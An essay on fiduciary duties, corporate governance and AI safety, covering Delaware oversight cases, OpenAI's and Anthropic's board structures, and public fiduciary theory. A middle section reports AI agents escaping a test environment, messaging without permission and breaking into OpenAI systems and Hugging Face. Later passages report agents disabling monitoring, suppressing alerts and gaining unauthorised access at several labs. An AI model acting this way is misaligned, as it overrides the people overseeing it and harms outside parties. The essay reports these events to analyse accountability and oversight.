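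Delaware law requires directors to try to oversee safety. Zurn wrote that it does not hold them liable "merely because a general risk materialized". This explains both results, since a board that sets up no safety reporting has not tried, while a board that holds 23 committee meetings plainly has. The duty produced oversight at Boeing, but neither case establishes whether that oversight made its aircraft safer.

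The argument that safety can be left to regulators depends on a regulator having the power to act. Where no regulator has clear authority over the testing of a new AI model, a court that leaves safety to regulators is in practice leaving it to the developer. The line between legal and business risk would also cause trouble, because a report that a developer skipped a test no law requires looks more like Boeing's staffing problems than its false certifications.

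### Who paid, and who was paid

The Blue Bell case shows how slowly these suits can move. The listeria outbreak was in 2015, the Delaware Supreme Court revived Jack Marchand's claim against the directors in 2019, and the trial did not open until February 2026. By then Marchand's estate had taken over the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Set to Face Persistent Outbreak Claims in Delaware* (2025).

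The trial did produce evidence that no minutes would have recorded. According to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026), the company's vice president of operations testified that Blue Bell had found possible listeria in its products in 2011, four years before the outbreak, and that the chief executive at the time stopped further testing and sent the ice cream out for sale. If that is true, it is close to the hospital example, except that a manager refused the test and the board may never have heard of it. The trial ended in late March. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) said the directors would very probably win because bad faith is so hard to prove, although their testimony about the company's reporting system had "raised the court's eyebrows".

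Blue Bell had also agreed in 2020 to settle a separate suit for about $60 million, but that settlement did not end Marchand's suit. The claimants were investors in a partnership that existed to hold a stake in the company. Pusey reported in The Texas Lawbook that Blue Bell would cancel a $45.2 million loan to the partnership and that investors who had no part in running the company would receive $15 million in cash over two years.

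These investors had lost money partly because of how Blue Bell was rescued. The shutdown had left the company short of cash, and it turned to an investor called Moo Partners. The Texas Lawbook describes a $125 million credit facility and a $100 million warrant (a right to buy shares) for an estimated 42% of the company. Moo also gained a third of the votes on the board, and the partnership's investors said this had devalued their holdings.

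A judge later ruled that Blue Bell's insurers did not have to cover the outbreak, which left the company to pay the $60 million itself, according to Food Safety News' *Blue Bell's insurance carriers do not have to pay* (2022). None of that money was for the people who fell ill or the families of the three who died.

Meta's case was about privacy. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the personal data of millions of Facebook users, and investors accused Meta's directors of repeatedly failing to stop privacy violations. They also said the board had agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission $5 billion to shield Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, from personal liability. The investors originally wanted at least $7 billion. The trial opened in July 2025. After one day of testimony, the parties settled for $190 million, less than 3% of the original demand, and a Delaware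 court approved the settlement in April 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) reported.

Insurers pay the $190 million to Meta, and Facebook's users get none of it. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Meta also agreed to monitor privacy more strictly, adopt a code of conduct for directors, and make it harder for managers to retaliate against employees who report privacy failings.

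These payments are somewhat circular. A company buys insurance for its directors, and when they are accused of harming the company, the insurer pays the company. If premiums then rise, shareholders fund part of their own compensation. Directors who are sued still have to hand over records, testify in public and face press coverage. Zuckerberg's case settled before he had to testify, which may suggest that directors care about avoiding public testimony. But a director who expects an insurer to pay has less reason to fear a large settlement.

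The promised reforms may be the more valuable part of a settlement, if they are new. In a shareholder suit about competition law, Alphabet, Google's parent company, agreed to spend $500 million on compliance. Before approving the deal, the judge pointed out in an *Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that this was a total, not an additional $500 million, and asked the parties about projected spending. She gave final approval that September but awarded the shareholders' lawyers $37 million of the $80 million they wanted, according to Law360's *In re Alphabet, Inc., Shareholder Derivative Litigation*. A safety settlement with an AI developer would need the same scrutiny, because a developer that already employs a large safety team could count its existing spending on that team toward the amount it promised.

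### How often claims survive

Few oversight claims got past the first hearing in the two decades after *Caremark*. Two did in quick succession in 2019, *Marchand* and a case about the drug developer Clovis (Skadden, *Delaware Courts Examine Caremark After Marchand and Clovis*, 2020).

Courts let shareholder claims proceed more often in the first year or so after *Marchand* than they did later. *Three Lessons From Three Years* (2023) examined 21 published trial court opinions that followed the case. Between June 2019 and August 2020, four of nine claims survived, or about 44%. Only one of the next twelve did, the first Boeing case. Overall, five of the 21 survived, a little under a quarter.

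These figures are too small to support fine comparisons, and they measure only whether a case could continue. A case that continues may still fail at trial. The count also leaves out companies that settled before a ruling and shareholders who inspected the records and decided not to sue. Debevoise describes a similar pattern since 2023, in which the court dismissed claims against the directors of several companies but let claims proceed when they included specific facts about ignored warnings.

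In the Teligent case, claims against two of the drug company's leaders survived in 2025. The company had gone bankrupt in 2021 after increasingly harsh notices from the US drug regulator. Unusually, the administrator of its bankruptcy plan replaced the shareholder who had first sued, as the National Law Review explains. Someone who already controls a company's claims does not need the old board's permission to sue. This may be the easiest way to enforce the duty, but it is usually available only after the company has collapsed.

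*Oversizing Caremark* (Shiman, 2025), the most complete study, analyses every Delaware oversight case since the doctrine began. It finds that courts rarely hold anyone liable, but that boards have changed their practices because they believe the law has become stricter. If this is right, the duty works largely through legal advice. A law firm warns its clients about *Marchand*, and a board that has never discussed safety puts it on the agenda. That is a real achievement, and it costs less than a trial. But it depends on directors overestimating their risk, and the advice they now receive about the second Boeing case is much more reassuring.

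### The suit against Alphabet's board

Shareholders have begun to bring similar claims about AI, though so far over copyright and privacy. On 11 November 2026 Phil Rosen sued 13 directors and executives of Alphabet in a federal court in California. *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (Rijo, 2026) reports his allegation that they let Google train its models on pirated books, scraped images, copied music and recorded voices while telling investors this was "responsible AI". Rosen, represented by the same law firm, had already sued Apple's leaders that year, and Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* reports a very similar accusation about copyrighted works.

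Rosen alleges that Alphabet's leaders harmed the company by exposing it to claims from the authors, artists, musicians and voice professionals who are suing Google. Alphabet also spent $169.6 billion on share buybacks between April 2023 and November 2025, and he says it overpaid because the price was inflated by investors not knowing about the legal risk. He wants damages, the return of executives' pay, and better board supervision of compliance with copyright and biometric privacy law.

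Any money from Rosen's suit would go to Alphabet, so a novelist whose book Google allegedly copied would have to win her own case to be compensated. If she did, her damages would add to the loss Rosen wants Alphabet's leaders to pay for.

The complaint accuses the directors of adopting an unlawful business strategy, as Massey's shareholders accused theirs. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* reports that it also accuses them of ignoring warnings. Rosen has an advantage over Boeing's shareholders on this second claim, because Alphabet's directors can hardly say they did not know what well-publicised lawsuits against Google alleged. But a lawsuit is only an accusation, and lawyers still dispute how far copyright law allows developers to train models on protected works. Directors who believed in good faith that the training was legal would have a strong defence.

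Alphabet's outside shareholders have few ways to object other than suing. According to the complaint, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026), Alphabet's directors and officers together hold 54.3% of the votes, nearly all of which belong to the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. The other shareholders would therefore lose even if they all voted against the board.

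When Rijo wrote at the end of November, Alphabet had not yet responded and no court had tested the allegations. By May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI, so how judges will treat one can only be inferred from cases about aircraft, ice cream and privacy.

Those cases suggest that a claim about dangerous AI would be harder to bring than Rosen's. He can point to copyright and privacy statutes and to people already suing under them. A shareholder who complained that a developer had released a model without adequate tests would need to identify a law the release broke, or a warning of disaster far clearer than anything in Boeing's reports.

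Investors can also sue when a model is late. Bot Mutiny lists a proposed class action that accuses Alphabet, its chief executive and its finance chief of misleading investors about when Gemini 3.5 Pro would launch. The claim concerns their statements, not the delay itself, but it gives executives who have announced a launch date a reason to consider the risk of a lawsuit before adding another month of tests.

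## Companies that change whom directors must serve

Investors can sue over a late launch because a company's leaders answer to its shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading US developers, have tried to make their leaders less answerable to shareholders. Both run their businesses through public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must also consider other people's interests. Each has also added arrangements that keep ordinary investors from choosing the whole board.

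### A duty to balance

Delaware's corporation statute requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose named in the charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The Fletcher School at Tufts University points out that the board decides how to weigh these interests.

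This gives a cautious board some extra freedom, which Anthropic calls "legal latitude". An ordinary board that delays the medication model must be able to argue that the delay serves shareholders in the end, perhaps by avoiding a scandal. The board of a public benefit corporation can order the delay for the patients' sake, even while admitting that it will lose money.

Directors who have this latitude are not obliged to use it. A board that releases the untested model can say that it weighed the risk to patients against the good the model would do and the money it would earn. Under the statute, a balancing decision satisfies the directors' duties if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved. The hospital board read the papers and questioned the staff, so its decision would probably meet this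 standard.

The patients could not challenge the decision on this ground either, because the statute gives members of the public no right to enforce the balance. Only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue over it. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, so 2% would have been worth about $10 billion. A stock market listing would therefore let far more investors sue, but those who thought the board had given safety too much weight could also sue.

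Anthropic acknowledges that only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and that these powers push a board toward shareholders' financial interests even when the law lets it consider other interests.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a commercial subsidiary, which the nonprofit's board controlled. The board's directors owed their duty to the mission and had no duty to make money for investors such as Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion.

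On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They gave Microsoft almost no warning and the staff none. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Many of these employees also stood to lose money, because the company was arranging a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

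A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded in March 2024 that Altman's dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust and not from worries about product safety, so this was not a case of a board trying and failing to stop a dangerous model. The firm also found that the old directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

Still, the directors had clear legal power to remove Altman but could not make his removal last. They owed their duty to humanity, but the company could not operate without its employees and its main investor, who wanted Altman back. The directors were also badly informed. Helen Toner, one of those who left, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

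### The agreements of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business and have the nonprofit fund work in health care, education and science instead. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have objected, because both supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

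The attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead in exchange for about twenty commitments. California's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains one version of these, and a Delaware statement has a very similar one. A public benefit corporation runs the business, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the corporation's shares.

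The most unusual commitment is the mission-only clause, under which the company's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security, and not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". On other matters, they balance interests as the directors of any public benefit corporation do. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the original plan, welcomed the clause in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) but regretted that it does not expressly cover decisions such as lobbying, where profit and mission can also conflict.

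If the hospital board had worked under this clause, it could not have released the model simply because a rival was about to win the market. But a director might sincerely believe that the model would prevent more medication errors in those two months than it caused. Another might think humanity is safer if OpenAI leads the industry than if a careless rival does. Both arguments are about the mission, so the clause lets directors judge for themselves whether to act on them.

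The wording of the mission affects how easily directors can make such arguments. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. The clause still applies to every safety decision, but a director who favours speed now has slightly less wording to argue around.

The Foundation also appoints all the company's directors and can remove them. The company cannot change its mission or sell material assets without the Foundation's approval. Not For Private Gain points out that other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

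The Safety and Security Committee, part of the Foundation's board, holds day-to-day power over safety. Under a contract with the company, it can approve or refuse the company's actions on safety and security. It can require precautions, up to halting a release, even when a model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

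California can monitor compliance with these terms. Senior company staff must be available to meet with the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. The office gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or mission, and can hire experts to review the change at the Foundation's expense. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

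An attorney general is in a much better position than Boeing's shareholders, who had to allege bad faith by most of the board. If OpenAI fails to publish a required report or appoint a required director, the state should only need to prove that OpenAI broke its promise. The mission-only clause is harder to enforce, because a breach depends on what the directors considered.

The Foundation has its own financial reasons to want growth. Its wealth is mostly OpenAI shares, and it will receive more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee toward speed.

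### Who knew what before the Hugging Face attack

The new structure had its first serious test in July 2026, when it was nine months old. OpenAI was evaluating how well several models could exploit vulnerable software, and ran them with fewer safeguards than it uses in its products. Hundreds of AI agents, copies of the models working in parallel, got out of the isolated test environment. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The immediate consequences were limited, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), but observers called the incident the first real case of an AI developer losing control of its models.

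Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The dates 27 June and 7 July come from a later report by Not For Private Gain (2026). The date OpenAI approached Hugging Face, 17 July, comes from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff knew |
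|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reached the internet and exchanged messages without permission | One internal team saw instances of both |
| 27 June | Agents continued to behave suspiciously | Responders traced this to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal service | The security team repaired the service, but the leaders of the response did not realise that agents had been communicating |
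| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations | Staff had not grasped what the earlier behaviour meant for safety |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI did not know |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19–21 July | A security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity | Staff found the connection on 20 July, and OpenAI announced it the next day |

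OpenAI therefore had a warning about six weeks before the attack, but the people who decided to restart the evaluations did not have the full warning. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, says more bluntly that the company saw its models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. Both descriptions can be true, because a company's leaders do not necessarily know what one of its teams sees, and that difference would be decisive under the duty of oversight.

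OpenAI accepts much of the blame. It concedes that "this incident should never have occurred" and that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. It had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI later estimated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

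Nearly everything the public knows about why humans let the evaluation continue comes from OpenAI. The company asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and gave them about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. Forlini reports that it limited their work to the events of 7 to 13 July. That was a sensible period for studying the agents, but it began after the team had seen the warning signs in May and after the responders had advised against stopping in June.

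### What the safety committee is known to have done

The best evidence about the committee comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026, two months before the attack, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. He said that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that nobody had resisted. The committee achieved more than any shareholder lawsuit described earlier, because it acted before a release and didn't need a court.

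The testimony has limits. Not For Private Gain notes that the public does not know when or why the committee asked for the delays. The committee already had much of its authority in September 2024, so it may have asked before the 2025 agreements. The delays also concerned models on their way to release, whereas the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was an internal one OpenAI did not intend to release. The committee formally oversees development as well as deployment, but if it mainly reviews models before launch, it could do that job well and never examine a model that stays inside the company.

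Nobody outside OpenAI has established whether the committee heard about the agents' behaviour before July. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation. In September, the Chinese technology outlet CNMO科技 reported in *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026) that Kolter had still not commented publicly on the recent incidents.

Not For Private Gain concludes that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable, and rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only clause. The evidence of carelessness is strong, but the evidence that directors put profit first is much weaker, because a laboratory with no shareholders could also have failed to pass on a warning. Showing a breach of the clause would require knowing whether any director took part in the decision to resume on 7 July, and whether cost or a launch schedule influenced it. OpenAI has not published records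 that would answer this, nor the contract that gives the committee its approval right.

OpenAI's behaviour after the attack can also be read in two ways. It paused some training of models intended for release, and on 26 August it reported that its largest planned training run of this kind remained on hold, at significant cost. Directors who considered only the mission might well have ordered such a pause. According to Not For Private Gain, the company restarted its largest run two days later, and it released its Astra model in early September. An ordinary company facing investigations might have paused for about as long.

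The committee's resources are a more concrete problem. Its members are part-time directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation had hired people to give away money but had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's case that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

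Under the California agreement, the company must supply, free of charge, the staff, research and access to models that the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. If the committee lacks experts, the Foundation therefore has the power to get them, but apparently has not used it.

The committee also relies on the company's own safety staff, but accounts differ on whether one of the safety teams still exists. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI replied that the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The head of safety systems had announced his departure days before the attack.

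The Foundation made one reform on time. The agreements gave it a year to have a second director who, like Kolter, does not sit on the company's board. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on keeping AI systems under human control. CNMO科技 reported that he would join the safety committee. He is unlikely to simply defer to the company there since, according to the same report, he had written that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

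That still leaves nine of the Foundation's eleven directors on both boards. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' assessment of the first year, calls this a structural conflict of interest. If these directors considered removing the company's board, they would be deciding whether to remove themselves. According to the same assessment, Altman, one of the nine, holds more than $2 billion in companies that do business with OpenAI. Two directors who joined both boards in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Those companies may want OpenAI's products to be safe as much as anyone does, but they also want to be able to use them.

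The agreements provide yearly training for people who serve on both boards. They also require a majority of independent directors on the company's board, but let that board judge whether a director's outside interests matter.

The company must also publish an annual report on its progress toward the mission. It had not published the first when Not For Private Gain wrote in September, about a month before the anniversary. The coalition wanted the report to explain what "safety and security" covers, when the committee had used its powers, and how it had learned of the incidents. These are fair requests, but the agreement only requires the report to demonstrate progress, which OpenAI could do by describing medical grants and research results.

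### How the attorneys general responded

California opened a formal investigation into the attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A subpoena can reach the emails and internal messages that Delaware law now largely keeps from shareholders, so California may learn who knew what even if shareholders can't.

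On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta calls the company a public nuisance and its safety promises deceptive. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from the risky practices.

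The complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Incidents at Anthropic and Meta partly support this, as their models have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, although Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious.

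Bonta could bring nuisance and deception claims against a developer with an ordinary board. These claims concern what the company did and what it told the public, so he would not have to prove which interests its directors considered. If he won, a court could order specific precautions, which the mission-only clause does not contain.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic chose to change who elects the directors. In 2023 it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove some of the directors, and over time a majority. It must use this power so that Anthropic responsibly balances shareholders' interests with its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. (Christiano was one of the first trustees, so he has now served in both companies'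 experiments.)

The argument for the trust is economic. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the harm it does them, but the general public cannot because it has no contract with the company. Anthropic thinks AI could do the public unusually great harm, from security risks to threats to humanity, and that ordinary corporate governance serves the public less well as that harm grows. It therefore wanted at least some of its directors to depend for their jobs on people who did not stand to profit.

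Anthropic's trustees are more separate from the business than most of OpenAI's Foundation directors, but their power is less targeted. OpenAI's committee can stop a particular model, whereas Anthropic expects its board to make such decisions and the trustees to influence them through the directors they elect. If the board released a model that the trustees thought dangerous, the trustees could replace those directors, but the model would already be in use. Anthropic's directors also have no mission-only clause and may weigh profit against safety.

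Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. Its filing keeps the trust's right to elect a majority of the board but gives the seven co-founders most of the remaining power, as Fortune reported that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* Through a company, the co-founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. They lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing the vote.

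This protects the company from investors who want faster launches, which is presumably part of the purpose, but it also makes safety depend heavily on seven people. After giving away most of their shares, they would gain less from a reckless release and lose less if the company failed. Public shareholders could do little to stop them.

Critics have long objected that others can take away the trust's powers. From the start, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, argued that the trust might be powerless because Anthropic had not said how large that majority had to be. The trust's power has no end date under the 2026 filing, but Anthropic can still amend it.

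Anthropic replies that the trust is an experiment. Few people design such a thing correctly the first time, and a mistake that nobody could correct might be worse than one that shareholders can undo. Anthropic also made the required majority rise as the trust gained power. This answer is reasonable for a young company, but less so for one about to list on the stock market, when there is more money to be made by removing a trust that stands in the way.

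If the founders' share counts in a vote to amend the trust, no majority can form without them, so outside investors could not abolish the trust while the founders want to keep it. But the founders, whom the trust is supposed to check, would start any attempt of their own to abolish it with just over half the votes.

It is also unclear who could sue the trustees for doing nothing. The child in the family trust could take her uncle to court, but Anthropic's trust exists for a purpose and has no such beneficiary. In its announcement, Anthropic named no one who could enforce the trustees' duty. The company did not begin as a charity, so it also never had to bargain with an attorney general over giving up a charitable structure.

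### Permission without enforcement

A director at either company who wants two more months of testing can now ask for them without having to claim that the delay will raise the share price. This freedom is valuable, and Kolter's testimony suggests that people at OpenAI have used it. Managers who want to overrule a committee also cannot do so just by pointing to lost revenue.

However, very little of what went wrong in July depended on whom the directors served. The team that noticed the agents' behaviour in May needed a rule about whom to tell. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who may approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A company devoted entirely to profit could adopt the same rules, and a regulator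 could require them of both that company and OpenAI.

The agreements already allow the Foundation to hire testers who report to the safety committee, ask for regular reports on models that stay inside the company, and appoint more directors who serve on only one board. Christiano's appointment may make some of these steps more likely, but most of the directors who would have to insist on them also sit on the company's board.

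The public cannot sue OpenAI's directors for neglecting its mission, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware can, because OpenAI began as a charity and made promises to them when it restructured. Enforcing the directors' duty to humanity therefore depends largely on how much of their lawyers' time these two elected officials give to it.

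## The duties of public officials and states

If California's attorney general had not investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, a court probably would not have forced him to, because American judges generally let officials decide which cases to pursue. But officials hold power on other people's behalf, much as an uncle might hold a child's money, and some legal scholars argue that they owe fiduciary duties too. On that view, a minister who carelessly lets developers release dangerous models breaches a duty as well as making bad policy.

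### Public office as a trust

Locke and Milton called kings trustees in the seventeenth century. *Fiduciary Government*, by Criddle, Fox-Decent and colleagues, introduces the modern version of this idea, in which officials have powers and obligations "comparable to those of agents, trustees, and other fiduciaries".

Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent make the fullest argument that states owe duties to the people they govern in their book *Fiduciaries of Humanity*, which Davis examines in *The Private Law State*. They begin with private law, where a person who receives discretionary power over someone else's interests takes on duties of loyalty and care. A state has this kind of power over everyone it governs, since it can tax them, imprison them and decide what risks companies may expose them to. Hardly anyone has consented to this power, but parents also have duties to children who never consented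 to theirs. Criddle and Fox-Decent argue that international law, by recognising a state as sovereign, entrusts it with power for the benefit of the people subject to it, and that the duty to serve them is therefore part of sovereignty.

*Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory* (2016) concludes that it must always be possible to interpret a state's actions as taken "on behalf of every agent subject to the state's power". The duty of care requires an official to define the problem, work out which responses the law allows, weigh them and arrive at an objectively reasonable justification. This is close to the standard for company directors in Delaware. A health minister deciding whether to require tests of AI models used for medication would have to find out how such models fail and give a reason for the decision.

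Criddle and Fox-Decent also think that states are trustees for humanity and may not make policy alone when the side effects damage foreigners' rights. If so, American officials owe something to a patient in Kenya who receives the wrong dose because of an American AI model. Davis points out that this conclusion needs a moral premise that fiduciary law doesn't supply. Directors owe fiduciary duties to shareholders, not to everyone the company affects, and a state could likewise be a fiduciary only for its citizens.

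Leib, Ponet and Serota (2013), in *Translating Fiduciary Principles Into Public Law*, identify three marks of a fiduciary relationship: one side has discretionary power, the other has to trust it, and that trust leaves the other side vulnerable. Voters and their representatives fit this description, but it is harder to say whom a representative serves. The paper's example is Assemblywoman X, who represents District 77 in the 150-member New York State Assembly. She votes on criminal law and the budget for the whole state, and if she helped redraw voting districts in a swing state, her decisions could affect the entire country. Leib, Ponet and Serota think she is probably a fiduciary for both her district and the state, and that the state should come first when the two conflict.

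### Conflicting interests and the role of courts

In *The false promise of fiduciary government*, Davis doubts the whole project of treating public officials as fiduciaries. A trustee has a definite beneficiary, and a director can at least aim to make the company more valuable, but officials serve people who want incompatible things. A health minister is responsible both for patients whom an untested AI model would injure and for patients whom it would save from an exhausted nurse's mistake. Loyalty to "the public" does not settle how long patients should wait for the model to be tested.

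Davis also describes a trade-off in borrowing from private law. Precise rules, such as the one that lets disinterested directors approve a colleague's deal with the company, fit government badly. General ideas such as loyalty fit better but are too vague to decide a case. The US government comes about as close as a government can to being an ordinary trustee when it manages property for Native American nations, but even then courts do not always treat it as one. In *United States v. Jicarilla Apache Nation* (2011), the Supreme Court declined to use private trust law to make the government disclose information about its management.

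Judges might also use a broad duty to impose their own policies. Jackson, in *Public and Private Fiduciaries*, imagines a court striking down a climate law because legislators had not given enough thought to research by fossil fuel companies. Similarly, a duty of care that let patients challenge a government's inaction on AI might also let developers challenge its precautions, such as a testing requirement. Bray and Miller, in *Against Fiduciary Constitutionalism*, argue that reading such duties into the US Constitution is bad fiduciary law and bad constitutional law.

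One reply is that officials whose beneficiaries disagree should at least consider all of them. Criddle (2010), in *Fiduciary Administration*, wanted government agencies to act deliberatively and reasonably for the public's welfare instead of following passing opinion. A court could check whether the minister had considered the patients without deciding how much weight they deserved. This answers the worry about conflicting interests well, but American courts already review agencies' reasoning under ordinary administrative law, so it isn't clear what calling the duty "fiduciary" adds.

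Supporters of the theory also disagree about motives. Leib and Galoob argued in 2016 that fiduciary duties govern how a person deliberates as well as what she does, and require her to act for the right reasons. Criddle and Fox-Decent replied that a fiduciary can meet her legal duty whether she serves her beneficiary out of devotion or fear of punishment. Their version would be easier to enforce. If a developer had promised the minister a job, a rule against conflicts of interest would apply to the promise itself, and nobody would have to prove what the minister was thinking when he rejected the tests.

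Leib, Ponet and Serota largely share Davis's doubts about enforcement. They observe that courts rarely punish even private fiduciaries, and that in politics much of the enforcement comes from elections, newspapers and watchdog groups. Jackson thinks company law is the closest private parallel because shareholders, like voters, have varied interests and can vote their leaders out. But children and foreigners, who may be among the people an AI model harms, cannot vote. The theory gives them a moral complaint against the official but usually no claim they can take to court.

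### Suing the American government

In the US, an injured person who sues an official usually faces an immunity defense first. Members of Congress cannot be sued over their votes, judges and prosecutors have absolute immunity for their core work, and under *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982) a president owes no damages for official acts. Most other officials have qualified immunity when sued for violating constitutional rights, so they owe damages only if they violated a clearly established right that a reasonable official would have known about. No court has clearly established a right to government protection from an untested AI model.

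When someone sues a federal employee for ordinary negligence on the job, a 1988 statute makes the United States the defendant instead. The claim falls under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence but excludes claims based on "discretionary functions", even if the official abused that discretion. Congress included this exclusion to keep judges from reconsidering public policy in damages suits.

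Two Supreme Court cases show where this exclusion applies. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), victims of a fire on a Boeing 707 claimed that federal inspectors had negligently certified the aircraft. The court rejected the claim because the regulator's choice to spot-check manufacturers' work, instead of examining everything, was a policy decision about how to use limited inspectors. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a baby had caught polio from an oral vaccine, and his family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without receiving test data that the rules required. The court let this claim proceed because an official has no discretion to ignore a specific instruction.

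If a federal agency had to approve medication models, the hospital patients' chances of winning a lawsuit would depend on similar details. They would probably lose if Congress had told the agency to approve models it considered safe and the agency judged poorly. They would have a much better case if a regulation required testing each model on contradictory patient records and an official approved one without that test. At present, the government could say that it had no instructions to test anything.

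The US Constitution's guarantee of due process limits what the state itself may do to people but does not generally oblige it to protect them from one another. The Supreme Court held this by six votes to three in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989). County social workers in Wisconsin had received repeated reports that a father was beating his four-year-old son, Joshua. A caseworker noted her suspicions but left Joshua in the home, and his father beat him so severely that he suffered permanent brain damage.

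There are exceptions for people in state custody, and many lower courts recognise another where officials created or increased the danger. Legislatures can also create duties to protect, and people can sometimes sue an agency that refuses to take a specific step that a statute requires. But known danger to a particular child did not create a constitutional duty, so a general warning about AI is very unlikely to create one.

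### Britain's accountability bill

British law treats the worst failures of public duty as a crime. An official who wilfully neglects a duty, or misbehaves so badly as to abuse the public's trust, commits misconduct in public office and can in theory go to prison for life. Judges developed the offence over centuries, and in 2020 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, criticised its lack of clarity.

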